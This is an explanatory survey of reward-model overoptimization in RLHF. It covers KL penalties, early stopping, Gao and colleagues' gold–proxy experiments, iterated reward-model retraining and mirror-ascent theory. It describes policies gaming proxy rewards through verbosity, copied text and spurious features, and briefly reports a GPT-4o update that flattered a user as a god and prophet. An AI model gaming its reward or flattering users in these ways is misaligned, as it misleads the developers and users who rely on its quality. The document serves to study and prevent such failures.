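# KL penalties and early stopping against reward-model overoptimization: what experiments and theory show

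## Reward models, KL divergence and how overoptimization is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments about which responses are better. Developers use it when they can't write a formula for quality, such as the helpfulness of an answer or the faithfulness of a summary. People compare responses, a second network (the reward model) is trained to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to score highly under that network. This score, called the proxy reward, is an imperfect measure of what people want. As the score rises during training, quality usually improves at first and later falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. Overoptimization is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the adage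 that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model earns higher scores even on new prompts, but the score doesn't quite measure what its developers want. Lambert's examples include verbose, confident answers that rate well without helping anyone, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025, after which the model validated a user's claim to be both "god" and a "prophet".

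Developers commonly defend against overoptimization by subtracting from the reward a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting point, or by stopping training early. A few definitions are needed to ask, in quantitative terms, whether the penalty achieves anything that early stopping does not.

### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF usually starts with a model already trained to imitate human-written responses. This model is called the reference policy, where "policy" means a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues started with a model fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts. They paid labellers to pick the better of two summaries and collected about 65,000 of these comparisons.

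The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response y has a hidden score r(y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model whose final layer outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to minimize the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the comparisons, which makes the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Since only differences enter the formula, comparisons cannot fix the zero point of the scale, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out.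 Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

The language model then trains against these scores. Most early work used proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round of PPO, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and another network, the value function, estimates what score to expect. An update then makes the tokens (word pieces) of better-than-expected responses more likely and those of worse ones less likely. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from its most recent version, but sets no comparable limit on the total distance from the reference policy, which can grow large over many updates.

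That total distance matters because a reward model is accurate mainly on responses like those in its training data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and a policy trained against it will produce answers so long that the pattern no longer holds. They had also seen models produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, also describes instability and even collapse when RLHF used prompts outside the reward model's training distribution. Larger reward models were more robust to unfamiliar responses from the policy.

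### Measuring drift

The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a fixed prompt, with π for the trained policy and π_ref for the reference policy,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)],

summed over all possible responses y. It is the average log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, over responses drawn from the trained policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

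A prompt with three possible responses is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the reference policy give A, B and C with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and let training change these to 0.77, 0.19 and 0.04. Then

KL = 0.77 · log(0.77/0.49) + 0.19 · log(0.19/0.49) + 0.04 · log(0.04/0.02) ≈ 0.35 − 0.18 + 0.03 = 0.20 nats.

If training instead made the policy answer C every time, C's probability would rise fiftyfold, from 0.02 to 1, but the KL divergence would be only log(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats. Because KL divergence grows so slowly with the probability ratio, some later proposals use chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself rather than its logarithm.

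Nobody can sum over every possible text, so developers estimate the divergence by sampling. They generate responses from the policy, compute each one's log-probability under the policy and the reference policy, and average the difference. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) notes that its KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

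### The penalized objective and its solution

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the KL penalty into RLHF for language models. Training with the penalty maximizes

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over responses drawn from π, r is the proxy reward and β sets the price of drift. In many implementations, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the reward arrives at the end of the response while each token carries its own share of the penalty, β times the difference between its two log-probabilities.

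This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few steps. Written as a single average, the objective is

J(π) = E[r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of

E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β].

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescaling so that the results sum to one:

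π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β = log π_opt(y) + log Z. Substituting this into the quantity to be minimized leaves

KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z.

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π_opt. Rafailov and colleagues then invert the formula to write the reward in terms of the policy. This is the basis of DPO, a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

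Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the solution as a Bayesian update in which the reference policy is the prior and exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence from the reward. A large β leaves the prior almost unchanged. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a flawless reward, because pure reward maximization gives no credit for variety. The penalty therefore also preserves diversity, whether or not the reward model has errors.

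Overoptimization depends on errors in the proxy reward, and the three responses above can show their effect. The probabilities come from an example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which also assigns the responses true qualities of 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The proxy reward mixes true quality with a spurious feature that is strong in C, giving scores of 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C. The proxy looks informative under the reference policy because C rarely appears and A is correctly ranked above B. But C has the highest score. Substituting these numbers into the formula for π_opt gives the following.

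| β | Probability of A, B, C | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.77, 0.19, 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 0.92, 0.01, 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 0.77, 0.00, 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.31, 0.00, 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.001 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

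Early gains come from moving probability from B to A, which raises both the proxy reward and true quality. Once B has almost no probability left, the only way to raise the proxy reward is to move probability from A to C. This raises the proxy reward very little and reduces true quality by more than half.

No policy with the same KL divergence as π_opt can have a higher average proxy reward, because it would beat π_opt on the penalized objective. This guarantee does not extend to true quality. In this example, a policy that always answered A would have a KL divergence of 0.71 nats and a quality of 0.90, which is higher than any value of β achieves.

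Real training also only approximates π_opt. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum in a small experiment with a known reward. Their policies were still well short of it after two million training episodes, but longer training closed most of the gap.

### Gold and proxy rewards

True quality is known in the toy example, but with real models someone has to measure it. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model at a range of values of β, then asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the labellers' preferences.

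Such measurements are expensive because estimating a preference rate precisely takes many labels, the differences of interest are often small, and tracing a whole curve means repeating the measurement at many points. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the labellers with a model. They took an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the ground truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies only against a proxy, but could still score any response at any point by running the gold model.

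The gold model is deliberately much larger than its proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are presumably too complex for a reward model to capture fully, and the difference in size imitates that shortfall. Ziegler and colleagues had tried a simpler version in 2019, using a sentiment classifier in place of the human. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (October 2026) still uses the method, taking a gold reward as the true preference and measuring KL from the supervised model.

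Measuring overoptimization with a gold model misses any gap between the labels and what people actually wanted. Gao and colleagues name this as the method's main limitation, and such a gap has occurred in practice. In the 2019 experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written references 96% of the time, although 71% of the model's sentences were copied whole from the post. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that their labellers had judged something other than the quality the researchers had in mind, perhaps because checking for copied text is a quick way to check accuracy. A gold model trained on those labels would score copying highly, so the gold-score curve would not reveal the mistake.

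The synthetic labels are also less noisy than human ones. Labels from Gao and colleagues' gold model are always consistent with one another, whereas the researchers in the summarization project agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. The gold and proxy models may also make the same errors, because they have similar architectures and pretraining. If they do, the gold reward will understate the damage from overoptimization. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings.

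### The gold–KL frontier

Plotting gold reward against KL divergence shows a training method's gold–KL frontier, which is the highest gold reward the method reaches at each KL divergence. Methods need to be compared at equal KL because β does not determine drift. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training, raising it by up to 2% per step when the KL divergence was above a target and lowering it when the divergence was below.

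KL divergence is still an imperfect measure. A policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting either reward score, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. KL comparisons are most reliable between runs of the same algorithm that differ only in the penalty.

In the toy example, a KL penalty can prevent the collapse that comes with unlimited training. Quality ends at 0.861 with β = 0.03, but at 0.400 with the weaker penalty of β = 0.001. Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons point the same way, since the summaries got worse only where the policy had optimized the reward model too hard.

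The other question is whether a penalized run reaches a higher gold reward than an unpenalized run stopped at the same KL divergence. Evidence that penalties prevent collapse cannot answer this, because early stopping prevents it too. A penalty that only halts the policy at some point on the unpenalized run's curve of gold reward against KL divergence is just a way of choosing when to stop. To do better, it would have to steer the policy towards better responses at the same KL divergence.

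Published sources conflict on whether a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance. Lambert's textbook chapter says it does. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of safety strategies for language models, says explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a KL threshold, citing the experiment in which Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient β.

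## The 2022 experiment that varied the KL penalty

The experiment behind the second view takes up three paragraphs of a paper in which Gao and colleagues mainly wanted to measure how far a policy can optimize a proxy reward before the gold reward falls, and how this depends on the reward model. They set the KL penalty to zero in all their reinforcement learning runs except one group, in which they varied the penalty coefficient β. The curve from the unpenalized runs is the baseline for that group.

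### Training without a penalty

The prompts came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow written instructions, and covered many kinds of task. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters on human demonstrations for two epochs (complete passes through the data), then trained it with PPO against one proxy reward model at a time. To compare proxies of different sizes fairly, they trained each on the same 90,000 comparisons. They excluded two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters because their accuracy was close to chance.

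Comparisons don't determine a reward model's zero point, so the researchers shifted each model's scores to give the reference policy an average of zero. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of one, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the reference policy's average.

The proxy and gold scores can disagree badly on a single prompt. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. A proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" at 0.23 and an answer about a tornado's swirling air at 0.90, while the gold model scored them at 0.48 and −0.34. Averages over many prompts follow a much smoother pattern.

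### The fitted curve

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward during PPO training closely follows

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data and log is the natural logarithm. Early in training the a term dominates and the gold reward climbs. The b term grows faster than d itself, so it eventually cancels the gains and then reverses them.

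Differentiating gives the location of the peak:

R′(d) = a − b log d − b.

This equals zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d* = exp(a/b − 1).

The second derivative, −b/d, is negative for positive b, which confirms a maximum. Substituting d* into the curve gives its height:

R(d*) = d* · [a − b(a/b − 1)] = b · d*.

The gold reward returns to zero, the policy's starting quality, when log d = a/b, or d = e · d*. Since KL is the square of d, this happens at e², or about 7.4, times the KL divergence at the peak.

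If a = 1 and b = 0.5 (constants invented for illustration), then d* = e ≈ 2.72, so the gold reward peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats. The table also includes the case where b falls to 0.4 and a stays at 1.

| KL (nats) | Gold reward, b = 0.5 | Gold reward, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 7.4 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| 20.1 | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| 54.6 | 0.00 | 1.48 |
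| 100 | −1.51 | 0.79 |

Reducing b by a fifth raises the peak by about a third and moves it from 7.4 to 20.1 nats. The peak is this sensitive because it depends exponentially on a/b.

The formula is an empirical fit, and it must be wrong very close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which removes this problem, but the new formula extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power law, d(a − b·d^c), but it needed an extra constant c, and the best fits made c so small that the curve was nearly logarithmic. They then fitted the chosen formula to the low-KL part of each run and checked it against the rest. This was a weaker test than a true forecast because they had picked the formula after looking at the full curves. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

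### Why the gold reward turns down

Noise in the proxy cannot by itself explain the downturn. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Responses with high proxy scores then tend to be good, but they also tend to have lucky noise. The share of any proxy gain that is real equals

Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)].

If the two variances are equal, half of each gain in the proxy score is real. That share stays the same however high the proxy score climbs, so the gold reward would keep rising, but more slowly than predicted. Writers on Goodhart's law call this the regressional form.

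A fall requires either noise with a different distribution or another kind of error. Gao and colleagues mostly blame the extremal form, in which the policy moves to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data and the learned pattern stops holding. They link the coefficients a to the regressional effect and b to the extremal one, but this is an interpretation of the fit that they did not test separately. When Gao announced the paper in a forum post, one reader doubted that the effects separate so neatly. The reply was that the separation holds for the simple noise model but that the rest is "a bit blurry".

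### How reward-model size and data change the curve

For PPO, the coefficient a could be held at one value for reward models of every size. Only b differed, falling smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the number of reward-model parameters grew. With larger reward models, the gold reward therefore peaked later and higher, as in the second column of gold rewards above.

More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. Gao and colleagues tested this in PPO with 12-million-parameter proxy reward models, but the constants did not follow as clean a trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes did little better than random guessing, which gives a validation loss of log 2, or 0.693. Repeating the same data hardly helped. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons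 gave 0.655.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* partly supplies the missing trend. Its experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for the square root of M. The fits of the first two formulas differed clearly only for the larger proxies.

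The accompanying theory assumes that gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. Under this assumption, the achievable gain scales with the square root of either the KL budget or log M, whichever is smaller. Raising M from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 therefore raises the limit that the data puts on the gain by only about a quarter. The KL divergence at which the gain reaches this limit scales with log M itself, so it rises by nearly 60%. The experiments selected or reweighted responses sampled from the reference policy and did no PPO training, so they don't show whether a and b follow the same law.

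The size of the policy mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. They tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

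### Varying the penalty

Gao and colleagues repeated PPO training with different values of the KL penalty coefficient β, keeping the policy and the proxy reward model at 1.2 billion parameters each. They plotted the proxy reward and the gold reward against the KL divergence throughout each run.

At a given KL divergence, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than the run without one. This is unsurprising, because the exact solution to the penalized objective has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence. Unpenalized PPO has no term in its objective that discourages drift from the reference policy.

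The curves of gold reward against KL divergence overlapped for different values of β, so β did not help predict the gold reward once the KL divergence was known. The penalty raised the proxy reward at each KL divergence without a visible gain in gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other runs because of this wider gap.

The penalty did change how quickly KL divergence grew during training, as a third plot shows. KL grew roughly as the square of the number of steps without a penalty, but levelled off with a strong one. A penalized run therefore moved along the same gold curve as an unpenalized one, but took more steps to reach the same KL and eventually stopped at a point on the curve.

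On the invented curve with b = 0.5, a penalty that makes the policy settle at 4 nats leaves it with a gold reward of 1.31. An unpenalized run has the same gold reward at 4 nats and can be stopped there, but if it continues to 100 nats, its gold reward falls to −1.51. A weaker penalty that lets the policy settle at 20 nats, past the peak, gives a gold reward of 1.12. Changing β changes where on the curve the policy ends up but does not change the curve.

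### Doubts about the result

A reader of leogao's post asked whether anyone had quantified the equivalence. The reply was that the team had only observed that the gold curves overlapped, and was less confident in this result than in others in the paper. Small differences between the curves could have gone unnoticed. The same reader asked how far apart an early-stopped policy and a penalized one were when both were the same distance from the reference policy, but the team did not have that measurement.

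Another reader inferred from the differing proxy rewards that the penalty and early stopping must have produced different policies that happened to earn the same gold reward. The reader argued that this equivalence should break down as reward models improve, because if the proxy were identical to the gold model, a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence would also be a higher gold reward.

Runs with a higher penalty take many more steps to reach the same KL divergence. The guess in the reply on leogao's page was that the policy may find more ways to exploit the reward model during those extra steps. If so, a good enough reward model might eliminate the advantage in proxy reward, and the penalty would still not increase gold reward. On the reader's account, the penalty would begin to increase gold reward once reward models were good enough. Repeating the sweep over β with progressively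 more accurate proxies would distinguish the two explanations, but the published experiment used only one reward-model size.

The finding may also depend on the training settings. Gao and colleagues mostly used default settings for PPO and warned that the finding could be particularly sensitive to them. leogao wrote that the team had some evidence that other settings did not produce the overlap, though it had also seen the overlap again in other environments. All the experiments in the paper use the InstructGPT prompts. Gao and colleagues mention visually similar results on WebGPT, a system for answering questions with a web browser, but do not discuss the penalty there separately. They kept both the finding and the warning in the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023.

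Even in the "unpenalized" runs, PPO's built-in restraint on the size of each update slowed the growth of the total KL divergence from the reference policy. This restraint is separate from β, so the experiment compared the restraint alone with the same restraint plus an explicit penalty. Gao and colleagues noted that the built-in restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and said they did not know why. An algorithm without such a restraint might behave differently.

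### What "akin to early stopping" claims

Gao and colleagues wrote that the effect of the penalty on the gold score is "akin to early stopping". Some notation makes the claim exact. Write G(β, K) for the average gold reward of a run with penalty β at the moment when its KL divergence is K. The observation is that

G(β, K) ≈ G(0, K)

for the values of β they tried and the KL divergences that those runs reached. Early stopping on an unpenalized run could therefore reach any point on the gold–KL frontier that a penalized run reached. If P(β, K) is the corresponding proxy reward, then P(β, K) was greater than P(0, K).

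The claim is about average gold reward. Policies with the same average can still differ, and the proxy curves show that these did. The penalty is also still useful for preventing collapse when a developer trains for a fixed number of steps and never checks the gold reward, but a developer who can tell when to stop reaches the same gold reward in fewer steps without it.

The result also does not mean that every penalized run ends near the peak. Developers still have to choose β, just as they would have to choose a stopping point, and the proxy reward is a poor guide to both. A developer who compared runs at equal KL using only the proxy reward would wrongly conclude that the penalty helped, because the penalized runs had higher proxy rewards.

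On this evidence, Lambert's statement that a larger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence is wrong for the setup that Gao and colleagues tested, where the gold reward stayed the same and the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. How far this result applies to other setups depends on why the curves overlapped and whether later experiments found the same thing.

### Why KL cannot rank different methods

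All the runs in the penalty experiment used PPO, so comparing them at equal KL is much more informative than comparing two different training methods that way. Best-of-n sampling stays close to the reference policy, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO builds each update on the last and uses far more KL to achieve the same improvement. It also overoptimizes at much larger KL divergences. PPO can therefore look safer at equal KL because it has done less optimization.

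Gao and colleagues found PPO and best-of-n more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL. PPO at first needed a larger proxy gain to match best-of-n, but later reached a higher peak gold reward. The fitted curve has a d² term for best-of-n and a d log d term for PPO, so no constant factor converts one method's KL into the other's.

The penalty experiment shows a milder version of this problem within PPO. The gold curves overlapped but the proxy curves did not, so KL does not fully measure how hard a run has optimized its reward model.

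### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Developers can also respond to overoptimization with iterated RLHF, in which they repeatedly collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model on them, and continue training the policy. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit, assuming that the constants a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up across rounds. The second assumption fits their PPO runs, where KL grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

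Split a total distance d into k rounds of length d/k. Each round contributes (d/k) · [a − b log(d/k)], and the k rounds together give

R(d) = d(a − b log d + b log k).

Retraining therefore adds b · d · log k to the gold reward. The a term is unchanged, which Gao and colleagues interpret to mean that retraining reduces extremal errors but not regressional ones. The formula also implies that the peak is k times as high and comes at k times the distance, or k² times the KL divergence. With the invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.5, four rounds would raise the peak from 1.36 to 5.4 and move it from a KL divergence of 7.4 nats to about 118. They expected the prediction to fail beyond some number of rounds, because the fitted curve must break down when each round covers too short a distance.

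Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and their main proxies 70 million, and each round added preferences on 1,000 instructions. The results generally went in the predicted direction. After one round, the gold reward fell below zero at KL divergences above about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those divergences, at least when each round restarted from the reference policy. But some overoptimization remained, and the gains shrank after about three rounds, whereas under the formula every round raises the peak by the same amount.

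The most successful method, which differed from the one in the formula, pooled the comparisons from every round and restarted from the reference policy each time. Distances therefore did not add up across rounds, and the reward model had four times as much data by the end. The extra data cannot fully explain the improvement, because training the reward model on only the newest comparisons also beat a single round. Continuing from the previous round's policy, which is closest to what the formula describes, did worst, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

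That failure is only an indirect test of the formula. The predicted benefit comes from optimizing against each reward model for only a short distance and stopping before the gold reward falls. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 PPO steps in every round, long enough to overoptimize, and started the next round from the resulting policy. They found such policies hard to repair and concluded that early stopping matters more when a round doesn't restart from the reference policy. A direct test would also continue from the last policy but would end each round near the peak of the gold reward.

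The value of b, assumed constant, may also change for the worse. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that retraining can reinforce a reward model's errors. The policy's outputs determine which responses go into the next training set, but ordinary PPO treats the reward model as fixed and ignores this influence. In an artificial task with a known optimum, the researchers retrained a small neural network on the 50 most recent samples. The policy first approached the optimum and then drifted away. This drift was most likely when the network was too small to represent the true reward, and giving it more capacity could help substantially.

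Wolf and colleagues also used proxies far smaller than their gold model, yet saw overoptimization decline over the rounds when they restarted from the reference policy. Restarting may have broken the loop because it discards the exploits the last policy had learned. Gauthier and colleagues didn't test restarting in their artificial task, so the two results are compatible.

A reward model can be retrained without new labels. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) reused the original comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy was more likely to produce. After each stage, they also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, standard PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time according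 to the gold model, compared with 73.6% for three stages of their method.

The reweighting probably contributed little to the gain. The method raised each weight to the power of 0.001 for stability, so even a log-ratio of 100 nats gave a weight of only about 1.1. In a separate comparison with a single random seed, standard PPO won 59.6% of the time and the three-stage method won 71.7%. Keeping the original reward model and changing only the KL penalty's reference point gave 67.5%.

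Moving that point weakens the penalty, so Ackermann and colleagues checked whether a smaller β would have the same effect. Tuning β improved standard PPO's gold reward, as expected if the default penalty had made the policy settle before its gold reward peaked. But no value they tried matched their method, either in the best gold reward or in the gold reward at a given KL divergence from the original policy.

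## Why early stopping can match a KL penalty, and how to choose when to stop

In an idealized version of training, runs with and without a KL penalty pass through the same policies and differ only in how fast they move and where they end. Their gold curves should therefore overlap, as they did in the 2022 experiment. Real training departs from this ideal in ways that could favour either defence. A developer who relies on early stopping still needs a signal other than the proxy reward to decide when to stop.

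### One path of policies

Suppose each update finds the best possible trade between proxy reward and distance from the current policy. Starting from the reference policy, each step chooses the next policy π to maximize

E[r(y)] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_k),

where π_k is the current policy and η is the step size. This procedure is mirror ascent, which most papers call mirror descent even when they maximize a reward. The objective is the familiar penalized one, with π_k in place of the reference policy and 1/η in place of β, so its exact solution has the same form:

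π_{k+1}(y) = π_k(y) · exp(η · r(y)) / Z_k.

Every step multiplies the probability of a response by the same factor, exp(η · r(y)), and then rescales. After t steps the factors combine into

π_t(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(ηt · r(y)) / Z.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, state this result for exact updates. The optimum under a KL penalty is π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, so the two policies are identical when

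β = 1/(ηt).

Stopping after t steps gives the same policy as training to convergence with the corresponding β, and doubling the number of steps has the same effect as halving β.

A penalized run also stays on this path. Write s for the number that multiplies r(y) in the exponent. Without a penalty, s grows by η at every step. With one, the update multiplies each probability by exp(η · [r(y) − β · log(π_k(y)/π_ref(y))]). On the path, log(π_k(y)/π_ref(y)) is just s · r(y) plus a constant, so one step changes s to

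s + η(1 − βs).

If ηβ is below 1, the steps shrink as s approaches 1/β, where the run settles. With η = 0.25, an unpenalized run reaches s = 1 in four steps and keeps going. A penalized run with β = 1 reaches 0.68 after four steps and 0.94 after ten. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern in PPO, where a strong penalty made the KL divergence level off without changing the gold curve.

Another prompt with three possible responses shows what happens along the path. The reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −1, so the proxy is correct for A and B but 4 too high for the rare response C.

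| Steps at η = 0.25 | Equivalent β | Probability of A, B, C | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (reference policy) | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.47, 0.50, 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.32, 0.57, 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.08, 0.38, 0.54 | 1.97 | 1.99 | −0.15 |

Each row describes both an early-stopped run and a converged penalized run.

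The location of the gold peak follows from a short calculation. Differentiating the average gold reward g with respect to s gives

d E[g] / ds = Cov(r, g),

the covariance of the proxy and gold rewards over responses from the current policy. The same calculation for the proxy reward gives its variance, which is never negative, so the proxy reward cannot fall anywhere on the path. The gold reward peaks when the covariance reaches zero, which is the point where a higher proxy score no longer goes with a higher gold score among the responses the policy now gives. In the example the covariance starts at 0.20 and has dropped to −0.92 by the last row. It crosses zero near s = 0.76, at a KL divergence of about 0.13 nats and a gold reward of 0.48. With many prompts, the relevant quantity is the covariance within each prompt, averaged over prompts.

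### Where real training leaves the path

Language models don't train by exact mirror ascent, and the simplest alternative already follows a different route. REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method on which PPO builds, raises the average reward by following its gradient. Suppose each response has one adjustable number, its logit, which sets its probability. A mirror step changes the logit by η · r(y), whatever the response's current probability. A REINFORCE step changes it by

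α · π(y) · (r(y) − average reward),

where α is the learning rate. The factor π(y) means that rare responses barely move.

In the three-response example, a mirror step raises C's logit three times as much as B's, whereas the first REINFORCE step raises B's logit almost nine times as much as C's. If REINFORCE continues in small steps with exact gradients, the policy reaches a KL divergence of 0.6 nats with a proxy reward of 0.93 and a gold reward of 0.90, and C still has a probability below 1%. A penalized run that converges at the same KL divergence has a higher proxy reward, about 1.17, but a gold reward of only 0.36. Early stopping is far better here because REINFORCE is slow to raise the probability of rare responses, including C, the one that exploits the proxy.

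The advantage reverses when the rare response is the good one. Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE can then get stuck even with exact gradients and no parameters shared between responses. In their example, the starting policy gives a best response at least one time in six. As training raises the average reward, the probability of that response becomes exponentially small, and recovering it takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty towards the starting policy doesn't prevent this. The penalty must be weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy, and at that strength it pulls back strongly only after the best response has become very unlikely. Best-of-n sampling would find the best response in a handful of tries.

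Resetting the reference policy to the latest policy at regular intervals allows a strong KL penalty in each round while still letting training go far. With exact updates, n rounds with penalty coefficient β end at the same policy as one round with β/n, so choosing the number of rounds means choosing when to stop. Huang and colleagues prove guarantees about the reward used in training. If that reward is an imperfect proxy, the resets can carry the policy past the point where the gold reward peaks.

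PPO lies between REINFORCE and mirror ascent. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that PPO with a KL penalty towards the latest policy is approximately mirror ascent. The more common version instead uses clipping, which removes the incentive to change a probability further once it has moved outside a set range in one round. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, clipping mainly limits the noise from large probability ratios, while the KL term keeps optimization well behaved.

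Two more departures come from scale. Real training estimates gradients from samples, and a response with a probability of 1% is absent from about half of all batches of 64. An exploit can therefore go unsampled for a while, then spread quickly once a batch contains it. All responses also share the same network parameters, so an update that makes one response more likely changes the probabilities of many others, whether or not those changes increase the reward.

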